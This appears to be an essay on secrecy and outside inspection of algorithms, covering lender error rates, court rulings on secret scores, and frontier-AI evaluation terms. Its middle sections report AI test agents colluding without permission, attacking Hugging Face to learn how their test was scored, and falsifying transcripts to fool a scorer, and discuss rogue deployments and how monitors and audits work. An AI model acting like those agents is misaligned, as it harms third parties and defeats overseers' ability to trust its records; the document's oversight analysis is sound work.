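| 1 | 3% / 3% | 4% / 4% | A trade secret claim deserves the most weight |
| 2 | 40% / 41% | 44% / 45% | Broad disclosure, unless a better system would cost more than it is worth |
| 3 | 25% / 25% | 8% / 8% | The lender must justify refusing so many good borrowers |
| 4 | 10% / 25% | 25% / 10% | The lender must justify treating the groups differently |

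Lender 4 makes mistakes on 17.5 percent of the applicants in each group, so its overall error rate looks fair. But most of its mistakes in group A help the applicant, while most in group B hurt the applicant. Overall rates can also hide a group that gets worse decisions. For example, a system that is wrong for 3 percent of a large group and 35 percent of a smaller one has an overall error rate of only 10 percent if the smaller group makes up about 22 percent of applicants.

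Lender 3's errors show how its interests can differ from the public's. Suppose it has 100 good and 100 bad applicants. It loses €500 in profit for each good applicant it refuses and €5,000 for each bad one it approves. A more lenient rule would refuse 10 good applicants instead of 25 but approve 12 bad ones instead of 8.

| Rule | Lender's loss | Loss to good borrowers refused, at €2,000 each | Total |
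|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | €12,500 + €40,000 = €52,500 | €50,000 | €102,500 |
| Lenient | €5,000 + €60,000 = €65,000 | €20,000 | €85,000 |

The lender prefers the strict rule because it doesn't bear the applicants' losses. The lenient rule is better for everyone in the table taken together, but the strict rule would be better overall if each borrower who defaults also lost more than €4,375. Lender 3 might therefore have a good justification for the strict rule, but it should be required to provide it.

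If an owner can't justify a system's errors, Cofone and Strandburg would require it to disclose more in stages, perhaps starting with the data sources and the outcome the system predicts, then moving to parts of the code or a confidential review by an auditor. Unequal errors would, in their proposal, create a presumption that the owner can rebut.

That is wise, because unequal error rates can arise without neglect or bias, as with the earlier COMPAS-style score that meant the same risk in both groups. Cofone and Strandburg go too far in saying that equal error profiles make it reasonable to conclude that a system is unbiased, because the outcome the system predicts may itself be biased, as when a hospital system uses past spending to measure medical need.

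A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest comparing approval rates between groups when error rates are unavailable, and they would treat an owner's failure to estimate its system's errors as a warning. A lender could also approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. It would lose some money, but it would learn how many good customers it turns away.

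### How courts have treated secrecy

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a tool whose developer kept its weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check his own answers and criminal record and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the scores' limits, including that the developer had not disclosed how it weighs the factors.

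This protects a defendant against errors in the data entered, but not against errors in how the system weights that data. The warning is also of limited use to a judge, who learns that part of the method is secret but not whether to adjust the score up or down.

A federal court in Texas was more sceptical in 2017. Houston's school district had used secret software from the company SAS to rate teachers by their students' test results, and could dismiss those with low ratings. The teachers' union argued that nobody could verify the ratings. The district conceded that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and that the rerun might change other teachers' ratings.

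The judge let the union's due process claim go to trial but didn't order SAS to reveal its code. He reasoned that if a public employer's secret method is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop the employer from using it and leave the trade secret intact. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on ratings they could not verify. This remedy is useful when the decision-maker can do without the software, and it gives vendors a commercial reason to make their products checkable, but it would not have let any teacher find out whether her rating was right.

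The European Union's highest court, the CJEU, has since developed a way to examine the secret. According to its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was actually good. D&B told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, but cited trade secrecy to avoid saying more.

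In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. But Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the decision, accepted that D&B had done enough, although the company had added nothing. CK went to court again, and an expert appointed by the judge listed what D&B should disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the formula
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different people received the same value
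- a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The last item could expose other people's data, and the formula was what D&B most wanted to protect. The CJEU ruled that a trade secret does not automatically override the right to an explanation. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central passage, which requires a company to give the information it claims is secret to a supervisory authority or court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

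According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the ruling also means that a detailed account of every step is not an adequate explanation, because it is not concise and intelligible. This protects applicants from companies that would send them mathematics they can't follow. But a short, clear explanation may be false, and the expert's list was meant to let CK check for that. An authority could make sure applicants get an explanation that is both clear and accurate by testing the full formula in private and checking that the plain explanation matches it. A zero-knowledge proof could help confirm that D&B had applied that formula to CK.

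This is the best of the three approaches for the person affected, because someone other than the company examines the secrecy claim. But it depends on authorities having enough time and technical skill, and Mondaq expects the ruling to add to their workload and raise questions about when companies must consult them. The process is also slow. CK was still waiting more than five years after an Austrian court had found in her favour.

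### What secrecy costs the firm and its customers

Secrecy can hurt the company with the better product. Suppose half the hiring tools on the market are good and worth €100,000 to an employer, and half are bad and worth €20,000. Employers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, €60,000. If a good tool costs €70,000 to produce, its developer can't make a profit, and only bad tools remain. Cofone and Strandburg note that buyers may be unable to judge such systems even after using them. A developer of a good tool would therefore gain from publishing its error rates, especially if an independent auditor had checked them.

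Buyers also have trouble fixing what they have bought. Amazon built a program to screen job applications and discovered in testing that it disadvantaged women. Amazon could examine the program and its training data, and it abandoned the project. An employer that had bought the same program might have noticed that it recommended few women but been unable to find out why or correct it. The vendor may even have withheld the error rates from an employer that only wants to measure the problem.

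Customers of large language models have similar problems. Six of the 13 companies in the index disclosed no procedure for numbering and retiring versions. If a model starts to behave differently, customers may not know whether the developer changed it. They also can't fully trust published test scores, because no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions may do much worse on a customer's own work than its scores suggest.

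Secrecy also deprives owners of free help in finding mistakes. People who know the rules can report errors the owner missed, as consumers did when they complained about sudden drops in the new SCHUFA score. Some complaints will be unfounded, and sorting them costs money. But an applicant knows best whether an entry about her is wrong, and she can report it only if she knows the system used it.

Secrecy inside a company can also keep its own staff from finding faults. A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND on model theft recommends that developers let fewer people access the weights. This is sensible protection against spies and careless employees. But probes, autoencoders and circuit tracing all require a model's activations, so a strict rule could exclude researchers who might have explained a failure. A developer can reduce this conflict by letting staff read activations through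 a monitored service that doesn't let anyone download the weights. The same service could give outside auditors much of the white-box access they need.

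## The terms on which outsiders inspect frontier models

A company can let outsiders examine a model without publishing anything about it. The two sides agree on what the outsiders may see, which employees they may talk to and what they may publish. Almost all of these agreements are voluntary, so an evaluator that insists on better terms may get no access.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some had more access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early versions, which they tested for abilities such as deception and hacking. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, drew on the full text of a report that Anthropic published only with redactions.

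In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments," in which they run without permission, but could not make them hard to stop. A few months later, OpenAI investigated a real case of agents acting together without permission.

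### The investigation of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents began exchanging messages while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let in three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, but the investigators used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

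OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including their full chains of thought. At first it supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the attack. That sample can't be used to estimate what share of the agents joined in, because it probably leaves out most of those that didn't. For the last visit, OpenAI added a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the main message board. This set is a much fairer basis for the estimate that about 700 of 1,200 agents, or 58 percent, took part in the attack.

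The investigators also checked for missing transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Based on this sample, METR estimates that the agents in its transcripts wrote well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The check is strong against careless omissions but weaker against deliberate ones, because OpenAI supplied both datasets and could have removed an agent's messages along with its transcript. METR saw no evidence of redaction in the transcripts.

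The agents had also tampered with the evidence, falsifying parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts because they expected an automatic scorer to read them. All the falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A hash-chained log would not have solved this problem, since it protects an entry only after it is recorded.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Many transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if they averaged only one million, one person reading full time would need about 32 years. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the agents in the attack.

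These analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made some serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while making a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and acknowledged that it might not have noticed if Sol had lied. Another company's model could have provided a useful second reading if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with it.

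The agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The company would bear less of the blame if the test was flawed, but the question was still a good one. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be hacked in the permitted way, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

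The agreement excluded some questions that matter more for the future: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

### Which limits were necessary?

A limit on an investigation is technical if it would remain with full access and unlimited time. It is practical if more time, money or preparation would have removed it, and chosen if the company could have removed it by giving permission. The table sorts the main limits that METR reported.

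| Limit | Reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle falsifications might have gone unnoticed | Successful tampering may leave no trace in a transcript | Technical |
| AI agents did most of the reading and made mistakes | There was too much text for people, and no fully reliable AI reader | Technical and practical |
| Most transcripts lacked small parts | Some activity was lost, partly when systems reset | Practical |
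| Transcripts gave no exact times for single actions | OpenAI said that recovering them would take too much time and computing power | Practical |
| Six days on site | OpenAI's staff were busy with their own investigation, and OpenAI decided how long the visits lasted | Practical and chosen |
| Seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July | The agreement with OpenAI | Chosen |
| No direct access to data on OpenAI's systems | Investigators had to request each dataset | Chosen |
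| No queries to the main model | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it | Chosen, for safety |
| Thirty raw quotations from the agents' reasoning | OpenAI cited intellectual property | Chosen |
| OpenAI could redact any non-public information | The agreement with OpenAI | Chosen |

Most of the chosen limits have some justification. OpenAI said it ended the period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day, and the transcripts support this. But OpenAI had publicly described related incidents from before and after the period, and these were out of scope.

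The ban on queries kept the investigators from giving the main model the same kind of task with one change, such as making the task possible, to see whether it would still cheat. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. Locking away a model that had just attacked another company was sensible, but OpenAI kept the weights, so it could later allow supervised experiments on an isolated computer.

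The limit of thirty quotations is harder to defend. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100, so they had to paraphrase some of them for the public. Hiding large amounts of reasoning text protects a developer against distillation, but another 70 short quotations would hardly have helped a rival, given that DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train its smaller model. Individual passages might still have revealed something about OpenAI's training methods, but that is a reason to redact those passages rather than limit the number of quotations.

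METR had the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work. It stated that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. The exceptions include some details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. OpenAI brought in outsiders during its own inquiry, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and raised their limit on AI use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also let them come back when they found the data inadequate. Many companies would not have done this after an embarrassing failure.

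But METR also admitted that it worried a report like this might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that this concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Any voluntary arrangement has this weakness, because an investigator who depends on invitations has a reason to be gentle, even without being paid. The investigation therefore sets a stronger precedent for how much evidence a company can share than for who should decide the questions.

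### Embedded assessors

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, concluded that outsiders should be present before anything goes wrong. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. The incident supports this argument, since about 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

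Apollo also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff, can examine these procedures directly.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Companies also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace.

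Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators placing resident inspectors inside the largest banks, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (in Ukrainian). The comparison is only partly apt, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* detail the two organizations' agreements. The table compares these agreements with METR's at Anthropic.

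| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | For four months, selected models (some unreleased), training data, test results and monitoring records | For six weeks, a handful of models with full chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Company veto | None | No general veto, but limits on publishing what employees say | No general veto, but no published results on internal-only models |
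| Redaction | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments and may say whether a redaction was justified | Two reports, which may explain how redactions affect the conclusions | One report, which may say whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

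Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will use interpretability tools to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may do this work very well, but a consultant whose main audience is its client is not an external auditor in the usual sense.

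Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Its staff would not qualify as embedded assessors under the definition above.

### What the narrower terms prevent

Critics of OpenAI's programme complain mainly that assessors have too little contact with employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots.

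Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem privately would therefore have good reason not to approach them. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

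OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from such conversations. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having careless, mistaken remarks published, but when no other evidence exists, it also lets OpenAI decide whether readers learn what the engineer said.

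A more serious gap in Transluce's agreement is that its staff can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about it. Under that rule, the investigators in August could not have published their findings about the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. This is a useful safeguard if the committee acts on what it reads, but the public can't check whether it does.

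These restrictions matter more for some questions than for others. Transluce mainly wants to know how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour, and a handful of models and a good selection of tests may be enough for that. Apollo has to assess, among other things, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single counterexample would refute this claim, so even thousands of harmless transcripts can't establish it if somebody else chose them. To assess it, Apollo needs complete records or a random sample of them.

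Transluce can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should discourage unreasonable refusals if readers pay attention. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

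### Conclusions without the evidence

Good access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what the evaluators learned. METR's team held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took roughly 140 person-days (the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees), compared with at most 18 on site at OpenAI (three people for six days).

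METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

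For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in its October announcement. The work began two months before the announcement, so it may have followed older terms. Later reports will be a better test of whether the narrower categories lead to fewer redactions.

Redactions matter less when an auditor applies agreed standards. An accountant compares a company's books with established rules, so investors can learn something from a short verdict without seeing the books. Evaluators of frontier AI have no such rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that others can verify. She argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to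 rely on "opaque judgment."

METR's assessment illustrates her point, since it describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations. Readers who can't see this evidence can't tell whether another expert would have settled on 1.3 or 3. Anthropic could reduce the problem without publishing anything more by giving a second, independent group the same access. If both groups reached similar conclusions without consulting each other, readers would have more reason to trust them.

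Even so, the redacted report gave the public information that no outsider could have gotten from Anthropic's products. According to NPR, the report raised concern in the field about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help.

### Testing a model that nobody can copy

OpenAI's assessors work on its premises, and one of them, Transluce, also works on OpenAI's devices. This helps protect the model weights but does less to protect the assessors' tests. If a company learns the questions in advance, it can train its next model to answer them well.

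AVERI, the organisation behind the four assurance levels for AI audits, tried to protect both sides when it tested Google's Gemini. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the test as double-blind, because AVERI couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. It ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Such a test works roughly like this:

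1. The developer and the auditor agree on the program that will run in the enclave.
2. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key from the chip's manufacturer. This step is called attestation.
3. Both sides check that the hash matches the program they approved. If it does, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the auditor sends in the encrypted prompts, along with the keys to unlock them.
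4. The program runs the prompts through the model and encrypts the answers so that only the auditor can read them.

If the developer had secretly added a line that copied the prompts, the hash would not match and the auditor would withhold the key.

In the Gemini test, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot is good evidence that double-blind testing can work on a leading company's model, but the public can't learn from it whether Gemini is safe.

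Attestation establishes which program ran, but auditors still have to read the program to know what it does, and the agreement allowed some of the code to stay hidden. Attestation alone also doesn't establish that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. To establish that, the developer could publish a hash of the weights behind its public service and have the enclave check its own weights against it.

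The same method could support white-box audits. Inside the enclave, an auditor's program could train probes on the activations or calculate gradients, then send out only the results. A cap on the output would prevent theft of the model, since copying 140 gigabytes at one megabyte a day would take more than 380 years.

Enclaves therefore weaken the claim that giving outsiders white-box access would endanger the weights. They suit open-ended investigations less well, because both sides must approve each new program and investigators often decide what to try next only after seeing the last result. An enclave would help an auditor measure how often a model gives dangerous answers, but it couldn't replace the conversations with nine researchers that helped METR understand OpenAI's data.

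### What the law requires

Most of the terms described so far are voluntary. The laws now in force mainly require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with two of the main sets of rules, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

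SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

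Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rules | Start | Incident reports | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | Developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
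| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | No annual independent audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Required | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | 2025, for companies that sign | Deadline depends on the harm | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, those that could cause serious harm across society. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. They are also asked to give outside researchers free access to the most capable versions of their models, the chains of thought and versions with the fewest safeguards. As written, this is more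 access than most researchers get today. The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator could become a loophole, though it is reasonable while few organisations are qualified to do this work.

Fast reporting and independent investigation serve different purposes. A 72-hour reporting deadline gives officials time to respond to an incident, but the report comes from the company, which may not yet understand what happened. OpenAI's understanding of the July attack was still changing in August, while METR worked there. METR published its findings 44 days after the last day it investigated.

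The penalties are also small for these companies. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. A developer that feared a lawsuit over an incident might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to report the incident, if it didn't mind the damage to its reputation.

Cost is a weak objection to requiring audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with white-box access to all of a company's models would cost several million dollars a year. That is about 1 percent of revenue for a company just above New York's threshold, and much less for the largest developers. The shortage of qualified auditors is a better reason to start with narrower audits.

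Compulsory audits would also relieve the pressure that METR described at OpenAI. A company that must be audited every year can't respond to a critical report by inviting no auditor the next year. It may still look for a more lenient auditor, so regulators will need to decide who can choose the auditor and who can dismiss them.
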